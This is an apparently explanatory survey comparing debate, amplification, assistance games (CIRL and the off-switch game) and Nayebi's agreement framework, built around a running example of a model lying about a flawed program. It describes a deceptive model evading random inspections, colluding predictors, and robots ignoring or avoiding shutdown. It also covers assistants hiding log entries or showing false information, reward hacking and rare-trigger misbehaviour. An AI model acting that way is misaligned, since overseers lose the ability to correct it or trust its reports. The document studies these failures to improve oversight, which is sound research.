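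Random checks are more effective over a long series of programs. The judge has a one-in-eight chance of catching a lie on each flawed program, so on average seven get through before the first catch. After 18 flawed programs, the judge still has about a 9% chance of having caught nothing. If the developer withdraws the model once a lie is caught, this may be good enough for software where seven failures would be a nuisance, but not for software where a single failure would be a disaster.

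A penalty might also discourage lying in the first place. Say the model gains 1 when a flawed program passes and loses L when the judge catches its lie. With one check, lying pays on average only if

7/8 − L/8 > 0,

that is, if L is below 7. A larger penalty makes honesty the better choice, provided that the model cares about the penalty. The model in the example cares only about approval, so the checks may expose it but won't change what it tries to do.

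### Human questions and an opponent's questions

Irving and colleagues devised debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they describe the two as approximately equivalent. They divide amplification into a Questioner that proposes sub-questions, an Answerer that answers them, and a Checker that combines the answers. The Answerer is like a debater, and the Checker is like the judge. The Questioner takes the place of the second debater, but it learns to ask what a human would ask, while a debater looks for the question most damaging to its opponent.

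In theory, debate and amplification can solve the same problems, debate through long games between opponents and amplification through deep chains of sub-questions. This equivalence assumes that everything works, and doesn't cover what happens when the Answerer lies. Debate relies on lying being harder than arguing against a lie, while amplification relies on lying being harder than questioning a lie, with a human asking the questions. Amplification's assumption is more demanding when no human would think of the question that reveals the lie.

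An opponent can also save a lot of work. Suppose a person who can compare two holiday destinations wants to find the best of 1,000. In a debate, they need to make only one comparison, because the second debater will propose a better destination than the first debater's if one exists. Amplification would have to compare the destinations in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on for ten levels.

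Having no opponent has advantages, though. A debater has to defend the answer it gave at the start, while Christiano and colleagues give each sub-question to a separate copy with no answer to defend. Imitation also puts no pressure on a model to be persuasive, whereas debate rewards a model for convincing someone. In a comment on *Scalable oversight*, one critic bets that debate will produce deceptively aligned models at a lower level of capability than the other approaches under discussion. Such models behave well in training while keeping another aim. The same critic thinks imitative amplification is plausibly safer, but only to the extent that it is less efficient. The bet about debate is not a finding, but it identifies a real drawback of rewarding models for winning.

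### Adding an opponent to amplification

Irving and colleagues suggest a simple hybrid in which the Questioner trains against the Answerer and tries to help the Checker find inconsistencies. A human then doesn't have to think of the right question.

*A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* works out something similar in detail. A second model predicts how good each sub-answer is, and the human examines the one with the lowest predicted quality. A perfect predictor can lead the human down a single path to an error, as the opponent does in the prime-counting debate. The post calls the second model an adversary, but the model is trained to predict accurately and gains nothing from a bad answer. In the eight-module program, it would do the same job as the opponent in debate by giving the flawed module the lowest score.

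According to the post, if both models have aims of their own, they could cooperate so that the human is almost never consulted on some particular question. That would be worse than having no predictor, because the rate of wrong approvals rises from 7/16 to 1/2 if the predictor always steers the judge to a sound module. The judge could hedge by following the predictor half the time and picking at random otherwise. The rate of wrong approvals would then be 7/32 (about 22%) with an honest predictor and 15/32 (about 47%) with a colluding one. Hedging therefore loses much of the benefit of an honest predictor while barely reducing the harm from a colluding one.

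Hubinger's *Synthesizing amplification and debate* combines the two methods more fully. Each of the two debaters is a team of a human and a model that helps the human write the next argument. After each argument, another such team decides whether the debate should continue, and at the end it decides which side was more helpful. The model's training combines a zero-sum reward for winning, a score for matching the team's answers, and a penalty when an inspection of its internal workings suggests catastrophic behaviour. The method is plain amplification if every debate stops after the first argument, and it gets closer to plain debate as the debates get longer.

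A commenter objected that the case for debate depends on both sides playing to win, and the humans on these teams don't. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who dislikes paper might play rock a third of the time when told to play paper. To get all three moves played equally often, an adviser has to recommend paper half the time, scissors a third and rock a sixth. The adviser's recommendations then differ from what it wants the player to do, and a model advising a human debater could have a similar reason to skew its advice.

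Hubinger replied that the training should mostly end up as amplification anyway, so the debate equilibrium needn't be exact. But the reward for exposing a lie fades out along with the reward for winning, so the method again depends on helpers that share the human's aim. The post calls it "quite questionable" whether the resulting model would be inner aligned, and says this probably depends on how well tools for inspecting the model work.

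Another addition is to test the model itself as well as its answers. In adversarial training, an adversary looks for inputs that make the model behave unacceptably, and training penalises that behaviour. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* deals with inputs that no adversary can produce in advance, such as future situations that nobody can predict in detail. A deceptive model might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The adversary can't write down those factors, but it can describe an input that contains them. The amplified team would then inspect the model and work out how it would behave on such an input. The final product needs no opponent, but the method depends on a team that can read the model's intentions from its internal workings, and the helpers on that team are copies of the same model.

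## Assistance games with one reward for human and machine

Amplification relies on training to give the helpers the overseer's aim, whereas the human and machine in an assistance game share an aim by definition. The machine still has to find out what the human wants, and the shared aim gives the human a reason to help it.

### The parts of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's reward from their behaviour. A CIRL game between a human and a robot consists of:

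- S, the possible states of the world
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ after the human does aᴴ and the robot does aᴿ
- Θ, the possible values of a parameter θ that describes what the human wants
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive
- P₀, the probabilities of the possible starting states and values of θ
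- γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from a distribution P₀ that the human and the robot both know. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions and then see each other's actions. They receive the same reward, but the robot can't observe it directly. A pair of strategies is optimal if it maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

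The robot's goal is always to maximise the human's reward, and only its estimate of θ changes. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for them, without wanting any itself.

### Why the human teaches and the machine asks

Suppose a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

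If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. A human thinking only of their own turn would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a preference for staples, but not how weak it is, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own turn, but the robot infers that they hardly prefer either and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

In general, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. The human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Teaching helps the human in this game only because the robot's output counts towards the human's reward. In a simulated navigation task with 500 random sets of preferences, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert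 ones.

Asking questions is useful for a similar reason. A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the machine's later actions enough to justify the human's time and effort. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, built from language models, that estimates both the benefit of a question and the burden on the user. It generates several possible interpretations of what the user means, simulates the user's answer under each, and asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden.

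On household planning tasks, this assistant satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. When users could correct a wrong answer with little effort, it often answered without asking. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt like this, and they asked fewer questions the more reasoning effort they used. The users were also language models, so the results are weak evidence of how well the assistant would infer what real people want.

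### Reducing the game to one decision-maker

It is usually very hard to find the best strategies for two players who each know something the other doesn't. These problems are NEXP-complete, and general methods can take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because θ is the only private information.

The proof replaces the two players with a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule for choosing an action given θ. The coordinator then learns something about θ from the human's action. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker can't see the whole state. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so it has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and an optimal robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ.

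The problem is still large. If the human has three actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to choose from at every step. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), planning over the robot's beliefs remains too slow to do while the robot is working, though an exact solution exists for a class of problems in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step.

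The coordinator must also be able to program the human. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) drops this requirement and lets the human and the assistant learn separately over many rounds. In the long run, they earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

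In practice, researchers usually assume a fixed model of how the human behaves. The human then becomes part of the robot's environment, and the game becomes a single-agent POMDP. Solving it gives the best policy for helping the modelled human, who may differ from the real one.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that could prevent a human from switching it off. The robot can take a proposed action immediately, bypassing the human, wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. The human's payoff is 0 if the robot is off.

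Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and only the human knows which. A robot that shares the human's reward expects

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

from acting at once. If it waits, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so it expects

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Now take a robot that gains 1 whenever the action happens, whether or not the human benefits.

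| Robot's choice | Expected payoff if it shares the reward | Expected payoff if it gains 1 from the action |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.2 | 1 |
| Waits for the human | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot that shares the human's reward waits, while the other robot acts. Both are equally unsure what the human wants, but this uncertainty affects only the first robot's payoff. When the second robot acts, the human's average reward falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

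Sharing the reward isn't enough without the uncertainty. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability q, where q is at least 1/2, then acting is worth 2q − 1 and waiting is worth q. The advantage of waiting is 1 − q, which is 0.4 in the example but only 0.01 for a robot that is 99% sure. If the human also makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth q − e, and the robot waits only if

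e < 1 − q.

The robot will defer to the human only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 99% sure will override a human who makes mistakes 2% of the time, and it does so for the human's benefit. Overriding the human can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

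They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how steeply π rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. A human who flips the switch at random has π′ = 0, and gives the robot no reason to wait.

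A designer can't make the robot as uncertain as possible without making it less useful. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off: a robot that is too uncertain defers so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a proof that a robot facing a human who isn't fully rational will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

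The result also depends on the switch being the robot's only source of information about the human's wishes. If there is another source, the robot may do better by disabling the switch, learning from that source and then deciding for itself.

### The case for a shared reward

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer, so a model that fools the rater gets as much reward as one that does the task. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the human's reward parameters θ and on what actually happens, so fooling the human does not by itself increase the reward.

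*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an assistant that tries to install software on a remote machine. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. The remote machine keeps no log unless the assistant turns logging on.

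Without a log, the experiment is worth −1/2 on average, so the human doesn't run it and both players get 0. With a log, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and both get 1/2 on average. The assistant therefore turns the log on, even though the log will show a failure half the time. Earlier research cited in the paper found that RLHF can give a model a reason to hide such error messages.

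Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings, usually with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human sees the plan of a house and builds it on a small grid, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both gain a point whenever either of them places or removes a block correctly, and both lose one whenever either does so incorrectly.

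The first assistants that Laidlaw and colleagues trained, using a standard method called PPO, learned to build almost nothing. Most of the blocks the assistants placed early in training were wrong, and because the human's actions also affected the shared reward, it was hard to tell what the assistant had contributed. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

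AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. Like AlphaZero, it uses a neural network to suggest actions and estimate how well the game is going, but its network also predicts the plan of the house and the human's next move. The program uses these predictions to search through possible continuations. For training, the researchers built a simulated human from recordings of five people building houses, combined with a planner.

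With this simulated human, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the number of actions the human took from 245 to 179. With an assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate a human expert, the assistant built about 3% and the human still took 241 actions.

Sixteen people then took part in a study. After a practice round, each built the same house four times, in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They weren't told which helper they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. If they removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others.

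The study shows that an assistant can learn a complicated goal by watching someone pursue it. It did not compare this assistant with a full RLHF assistant or test for deception. The training program had the plan of every house and calculated the reward from it, so the assistant had no rater to deceive.

Most real tasks have no such plan. For training chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing descriptions of many tasks, simulating users who want them done, and having another language model judge the result. For code, hidden tests could supply the reward. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user, but it could still gain by fooling the judge or by writing flawed code that passes the tests. To reward an assistant for telling the truth about the program with eight modules, someone must already know which module is flawed.

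### When the assistant knows more than the human

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant doesn't know the version, but it has a piece of code and knows whether the code is the old or the new type. All four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

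| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an overall average of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only before running new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is the best the pair can do. So an assistant that shares the human's payoff sometimes acts without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational.

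Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without lowering the expected reward if it has no relevant information that the human lacks, and that it never needs to defer if the human has no relevant information that it lacks. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or the assistant less can make an optimal assistant defer less often. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL machine shuts down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to, including that the machine knows what the human has observed.

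These results raise a problem for supervising a more capable model. In the eight-module program, the model can find any flaw, and the judge's inspection can reveal only what the model already knows. If the model shares the judge's payoff, the pair loses nothing by letting it decide alone. The inspection is useful only because the model may not share that payoff, a possibility the assistance game rules out.

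An assistant that shares the human's reward may also limit what the human sees. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observation if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a more informative view. They found three reasons why a helpful assistant might interfere in this way.

An assistant may know something that it can't tell the human. Suppose a human asks for a list of available versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which versions will work with the other software on the machine. If the assistant can only hide entries, it should hide the versions that won't work. A human who knows that the assistant does this learns more from the short list than from the full one. The assistant doesn't need to hide entries if it can tell the human which versions work, or if it has no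 private information.

An assistant may show the human something false to learn their preferences. Suppose a human has to choose between two computers that both rely on ordinary processors, and the assistant will later have to choose for the human between an ordinary machine and one with graphics processors. If the assistant makes one of the first two computers look like a graphics machine, the human's choice will reveal which kind they prefer. The assistant does this to serve the human better later. If the two can send each other messages, this also becomes unnecessary.

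A helpful assistant may also withhold detail because the human makes mistakes. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth 0, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary identifies the better setting, and a long manual also shows how much better it is. Emmons and colleagues model a human who errs more often when the options look closer in value. With the summary, the human compares an expected value of 4 with 0 and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, they compare either 1 or 7 with 0 and get 3.86 on average. The assistant therefore shows them the summary instead of the manual, even though neither player has private information.

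In one simulation, a human chose among five products, and an assistant could hide some of them. When the assistant knew nothing that the human didn't, hiding products did only harm. The best number of products to hide increased with the assistant's knowledge. If the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, which meant choosing for them.

Emmons and colleagues avoid calling any of this deception, because a human who knows the assistant's strategy can still judge correctly how likely each state of the world is. But an overseer worried about deception usually doesn't know the model's strategy. If a model hides a line from a log, the overseer can't tell from that alone whether it did so to help or to mislead.

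### When the machine has the wrong reward

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) looks at what happens if programmers make a mistake in the reward function R. In his example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human (2 or −50), and a safe action is worth 1. But in 10% of cases, a programmer gets a sign wrong, and the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ (2 or 54).

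Both of these numbers are above 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human advises. It is still uncertain about θ, but none of the possibilities it considers makes the risky action a bad idea. The human loses 50 when the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which happens 5% of the time. The best average the human can get is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Adding an off switch doesn't help. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on, so it ignores the order to shut down. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that the robot draws correct conclusions about the human's wishes, and this robot will keep misreading them however much it observes.

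If separate code forces the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. The human then gets 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the human can give the order, if it can. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes working robots shut themselves down too, so the human gets nothing. If the reward exactly offsets what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, the robot is indifferent, and even a trivial benefit can make it avoid the shutdown button.

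Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even if much of the rest of the system is wrong. The robot must also have no reason to remove it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) moves further away from the assistance game. It proves that no single reward can guarantee all five properties in an earlier definition of a correctable machine, across a range of problems in which the machine can tamper with its own reward. It instead proposes several separate rewards in a strict order, with safety ahead of the task.

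### When the human doubts the shared payoff

Like Carey's faulty robot, a deceptive model acts on a reward that isn't the human's, but it also misreports its information. The human in an assistance game cannot account for this, because the game includes uncertainty about the human's reward but not about the machine's.

A human can allow for the possibility of deception outside the game. Emmons and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know an assistant's strategy can assign probabilities to the possible strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. In the eight-module program, let p be the probability that the adviser is deceptive, in which case it always says "safe". Otherwise it shares the human's payoff and reports the truth. The human hears "safe", opens one module at random and finds nothing wrong.

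This happens with every sound program, which has probability 1/2. It also happens with a flawed program if the adviser is deceptive and the human opens one of the seven sound modules, which has probability 1/2 × p × 7/8. The probability that the program is safe is therefore

(1/2) / (1/2 + 7p/16) = 1 / (1 + 7p/8).

By the same method, the probability that the adviser is deceptive is now 15p/(8 + 7p).

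| p before the report | Probability that the program is safe | Probability that the adviser is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1 |

The assistance game assumes p = 0, so the human can rely on the report without an inspection. At p = 0.2, the human is only 85% sure after both the report and the inspection. To be 95% sure, the human needs p to be about 0.06 or less.

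The last column shows that the human becomes more suspicious of the adviser after a report of "safe" and a clean inspection when p = 0.2. This happens because an honest adviser says "safe" only half the time, a deceptive one always does, and a single inspection rarely exposes the lie.

At p = 0, no evidence can raise the human's suspicion, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood of the evidence by a prior of zero. If the inspection revealed a flaw after a report of "safe", the human would have seen something that has probability zero in the game.

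Doubt about whether the payoff is shared matters more when the stakes are higher. Suppose approving a safe program gains 1 and approving a flawed one loses L. After the report and the clean inspection, the human should approve only if L is below 8/(7p), which is about 114 at p = 0.01 and about 5.7 at p = 0.2. A human who assumes the payoff is shared would approve however large L is.

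## The agreement framework that treats all three as one problem

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) presents a general theory of alignment that includes debate, amplification and assistance games as special cases. In the theory, several agents, some human and some AI, tell each other what they expect until their expectations match. Each agent's report is treated as a fact about what that agent knows, which is how a human who assigns no probability to deception would treat a model's report.

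Nayebi objects that the older proposals assume too much. Debate relies on a correct and unbiased judge, and an assistance game relies on the human and the machine starting from the same probabilities. The new framework drops these assumptions so that Nayebi can ask how much communication is needed for alignment, whatever method a developer uses.

### How announcements lead to agreement

The framework grows out of a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before they see any evidence, and then see different evidence. Aumann proved that their current estimates of a quantity must be equal if those estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

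Suppose two reviewers, Ann and Ben, check the eight-module program. Ann inspects modules 1 to 4, Ben inspects modules 5 to 8, and neither finds a flaw. Ann's probability that the program is sound is now

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3,

and she announces it. Ben knows which modules she inspected, and he knows that she would have announced 0 if she had found a flaw. So he concludes that her four modules are sound, adds what he saw himself, and announces 1. Ann reasons the same way about his announcement and moves to 1 as well. Neither has told the other anything except a number.

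In the formal version, each person's knowledge is a partition of the possible states of the world, with states the person can't tell apart grouped together. The program has nine states, one in which it is sound and one for each module that could contain the flaw. After her inspection, Ann can recognise a flaw in any of her modules, but she can't tell five states apart: no flaw, and a flaw in module 5, 6, 7 or 8. When Ben announces 1, she rules out the states in which he would have announced something else, which makes her partition finer.

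Scott Aaronson asked in 2005 how long such a conversation takes. In Aaronson's version, the estimates only have to come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ. As Nayebi reports the result, N agents with a common prior need a number of messages of the order of

N g² / (δε)²,

where g is the number of steps a message may need to travel from one agent to another. The number of possible states doesn't appear in this bound. Nobody can predict which way the next message will move an estimate, so the estimates follow a random walk with steps of about ε, and an estimate that has to stay between 0 and 1 can't keep taking such steps forever.

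### The agreement criterion

Nayebi extends this to M objectives and to agents whose priors differ. The objectives might be helpfulness, harmlessness and privacy. For each objective j, a function fⱼ gives every possible state a score between 0 and 1, and D is the number of states. The agents reach ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement if, after a fixed number of rounds, every pair of agents i and k satisfies

Pr( |Eᵢ[fⱼ] − Eₖ[fⱼ]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ

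for every objective j. Eᵢ[fⱼ] is the score that agent i expects, given its prior and everything it has learned so far.

The eight-module program has nine states and one objective, which is 1 if the program is sound and 0 if it isn't. A model that can locate any flaw assigns the objective an expected value of either 1 or 0. Before inspecting anything, the human assigns it 1/2. If the model honestly reports its expected value, the human adopts it, and the two agree exactly after one message.

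Nayebi measures how far apart two priors are by a prior distance ν. When each agent has a single prior, ν is the sum over all states of the difference between the two probabilities. If a second reviewer thinks the program is sound with probability 3/4, and considers the eight possible flaws equally likely, the distance from the original prior is

1/4 + 8 × 1/32 = 1/2.

Agents with different priors can see the same evidence and still disagree, so Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to them. Nayebi therefore adds a preliminary stage that draws on work by Hellman and Samet. The agents exchange messages until their partitions are fine enough for a single prior to account for everyone's beliefs. They then adopt that prior and continue as in Aaronson's version.

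### What agreement costs

Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, the agents must exchange at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits, whichever protocol they use. The logarithm is roughly the number of binary digits in a sufficiently precise estimate. Stating a probability to within 1/1000, for example, takes ten digits. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound and doubling the number of agents quadruples it, while ten times the precision adds only about 3.3 digits for each objective and pair of agents.

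The agents in this proof reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power, so better models can't get below the bound. The number of objectives could be enormous if people's values differ from one situation to the next. Nayebi concludes that no one can align an AI with "all human values" and that developers should instead look for a short list of values people can agree on. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the proposal for separate rewards in a strict order, is Nayebi's attempt at such a list, and one of its rewards is for telling the truth.

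The factor N² is less of an obstacle. The criterion requires every pair of agents to agree, so two AI models have to agree with each other as well as with the human. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but any one person is in only 9 of them.

Two stronger lower bounds apply to narrower classes of protocol. If the agents' final beliefs may not be further apart than their priors were, the bound becomes M N² (ν + log(1/ε)). If, in addition to some conditions on how the agents find a common prior, no single bit may change the likelihood of any state by more than a fixed factor, it becomes

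M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)).

The number of states now matters. Nayebi considers the restriction on single bits realistic, because people and models usually change their minds gradually.

In the other direction, Nayebi proves that perfectly rational agents always reach agreement after a number of messages of the order of

M N² D + M³ N⁷ / (ε²δ²).

The first term is the communication needed to find a common prior. A partition of D states can split at most D − 1 times, so the partitions of N agents can split fewer than ND times in total, and each split takes on the order of N messages. The second term is the communication needed for Aaronson's stage when messages have to travel around a ring of agents. This contributes a factor of N³, and dividing the permitted probability of failure among about N² pairs contributes a further factor of N⁴. Dividing it among the objectives as well turns M into M³.

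For the eight-module program with ε = δ = 0.1, these terms come to 36 and 1.28 million, leaving out constants. An honest model needs only one message, so the bound is a poor estimate of the number of messages needed in an easy case. Nayebi presents the algorithms behind it only to prove that agreement is achievable. In harder cases, the number of states dominates the bound. If each of 30 modules could be sound or flawed independently of the others, there would be about a billion states, and the first term alone would exceed 4 billion messages. The same bound holds for agents that can say only "high", "medium" or "low".

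Real people and models can't compute each other's expectations exactly and have to estimate them by sampling. Nayebi's upper bound on the time this takes is exponential in both D and N. Even for two agents with a common prior, one objective and the loose tolerances ε = δ = 1/2, the bound is a number of basic operations with about 19 trillion digits if the agents must also be roughly indistinguishable from perfect reasoners. But the bound applies to only one protocol, and a better one might need far fewer operations.

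Protocols that rely on this kind of sampling also have a lower bound on the number of samples they need. If two priors differ only by a tiny amount ν, the agents need on the order of 1/ν samples before they start to talk. Nayebi constructs a case in which ν is about e⁻ᴰ, where D is the number of states, so 30 states would require about 10 trillion samples. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable", because samples will miss rare states in which a model does badly, and that overseers should concentrate on the situations where failure would be most dangerous.

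That advice is sensible, but the criterion allows large disagreements about rare states. With scores between 0 and 1, a state with probability one in a million can shift an average by at most a millionth. Two agents can therefore disagree completely about that state and still satisfy the criterion at any ordinary tolerance. The same is true of a human and a model that behaves badly only in response to a rare trigger. According to Nayebi, the framework can also represent rare events, but someone has to write an objective that singles them out.

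### Debate, amplification and assistance as agreement

In the first version of the theory, published in February, Nayebi (2025) explains how debate and assistance games fit the framework. In debate, the two debaters are agents that must agree exactly, so ε and δ are both 0, and the condition that their expectations converge replaces the judge. In an assistance game, the human and the robot are the agents, and their shared reward is the objective.

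The 2026 conference paper adds amplification, in a table that lists what each approach can handle. The part that concerns the three proposals looks like this:

| | Assistance games | Amplification | Debate | Nayebi's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without a common prior | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Allows approximate agreement | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Covers several objectives | no | no | no | yes |
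| Covers many agents | no | no | no | yes |
| Takes account of the full history | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Works with limited computing power | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lets humans cost more than AI | no | no | no | yes |
| Tolerates noisy messages | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Has upper bounds | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Has lower bounds | no | no | no | yes |

Amplification and debate differ in only one row of the table, the one about approximate agreement, even though amplification relies on a shared aim and debate on opposed payoffs. Assistance games differ from debate in three rows, and none of those is about payoffs either.

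Some of the rows describe real weaknesses. Real users and assistants don't start with the shared probabilities that an assistance game assumes, and Nayebi's preliminary stage puts an upper limit on the extra communication they might need to make up for that difference.

The translation of debate is harder to defend. In the eight-module program, both debaters can locate any flaw, so when there is one, they both expect a score of 0 and satisfy the criterion before either has spoken. The translation leaves out the judge, who is the one who needs to learn something. If both debaters want the program approved and keep quiet about the flaw, they still agree perfectly with each other, but the judge has to inspect a module at random.

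Adding the judge as a third agent would partly fix this, since the judge's expectation would then have to match the debaters'. But the debaters would still have to agree with each other, whereas a debate can succeed even if the loser still believes its own answer.

An assistance game translates into this framework better, because the human and the robot share something in both. In an assistance game, they share a reward, and both gain when it is high. In Nayebi's framework, they share an objective, which is a quantity they estimate. An agent can estimate it perfectly even if it gains nothing from a high value, so the deceptive model in the example can correctly estimate that a flawed program scores 0 and still be deceptive.

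The table doesn't specify who the agents are in amplification or what they estimate. The natural reading is that the human and the copies of the model have to agree on how good an answer is. On that reading, the description leaves out whether the copies share the human's aim, even though the induction from one model to the next depends on it.

Nayebi lists honesty among the possible objectives, next to helpfulness and harmlessness, so the agents might exchange ratings of how honest a chatbot's answer was. But the framework assumes that the ratings themselves are honest.

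### When a model announces a false expectation

Each message in the framework is a truthful function of what the sender knows. An agent announces its current expectation or, if it has only a few possible messages, the range that expectation falls in. Listeners work backwards from the message to what the sender must have seen, as Ben did when he heard 2/3.

Suppose the program has a flaw, and the model expects 0 but announces 1. The human takes this for the model's real expectation and moves to 1 too. The gap between what the two announce is

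|1 − 1| = 0,

while the gap between what they expect is

|1 − 0| = 1,

the largest there can be. The criterion applies to what the agents really expect, so they have failed it as badly as possible. But the human can observe the model's expectation only through its announcements, and these match. The convergence theorem remains true. Its premise has failed, and nothing in the exchange reveals that to the human.

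Over many programs, this model always announces 1 and is correct for half of them. The real expectations therefore match only half the time, which fails the criterion for any δ of 1/2 or less. With one random inspection per program, the rate of wrong approvals is still 7/16. When an inspection finds a flaw, the human's partition cell becomes empty because no state fits both the announcement and the flaw.

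A human who knows that the model always announces 1 will ignore it and stay at 1/2. The disagreement is now visible, but further talk can't remove it. Nayebi's proof uses a lemma which guarantees that as long as the agents disagree, someone will soon receive a surprising message that splits their partition. An announcement that is the same in every state never surprises anyone, so the partitions never change.

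The framework allows noisy messages, and Nayebi mentions obfuscated intent as one possible source of noise. But in the theorem for agents with limited computing power, the noise spans a range no wider than ε/20. With ε = 0.1, that range is 0.005, and the lie in the example moves the message 200 times as far.

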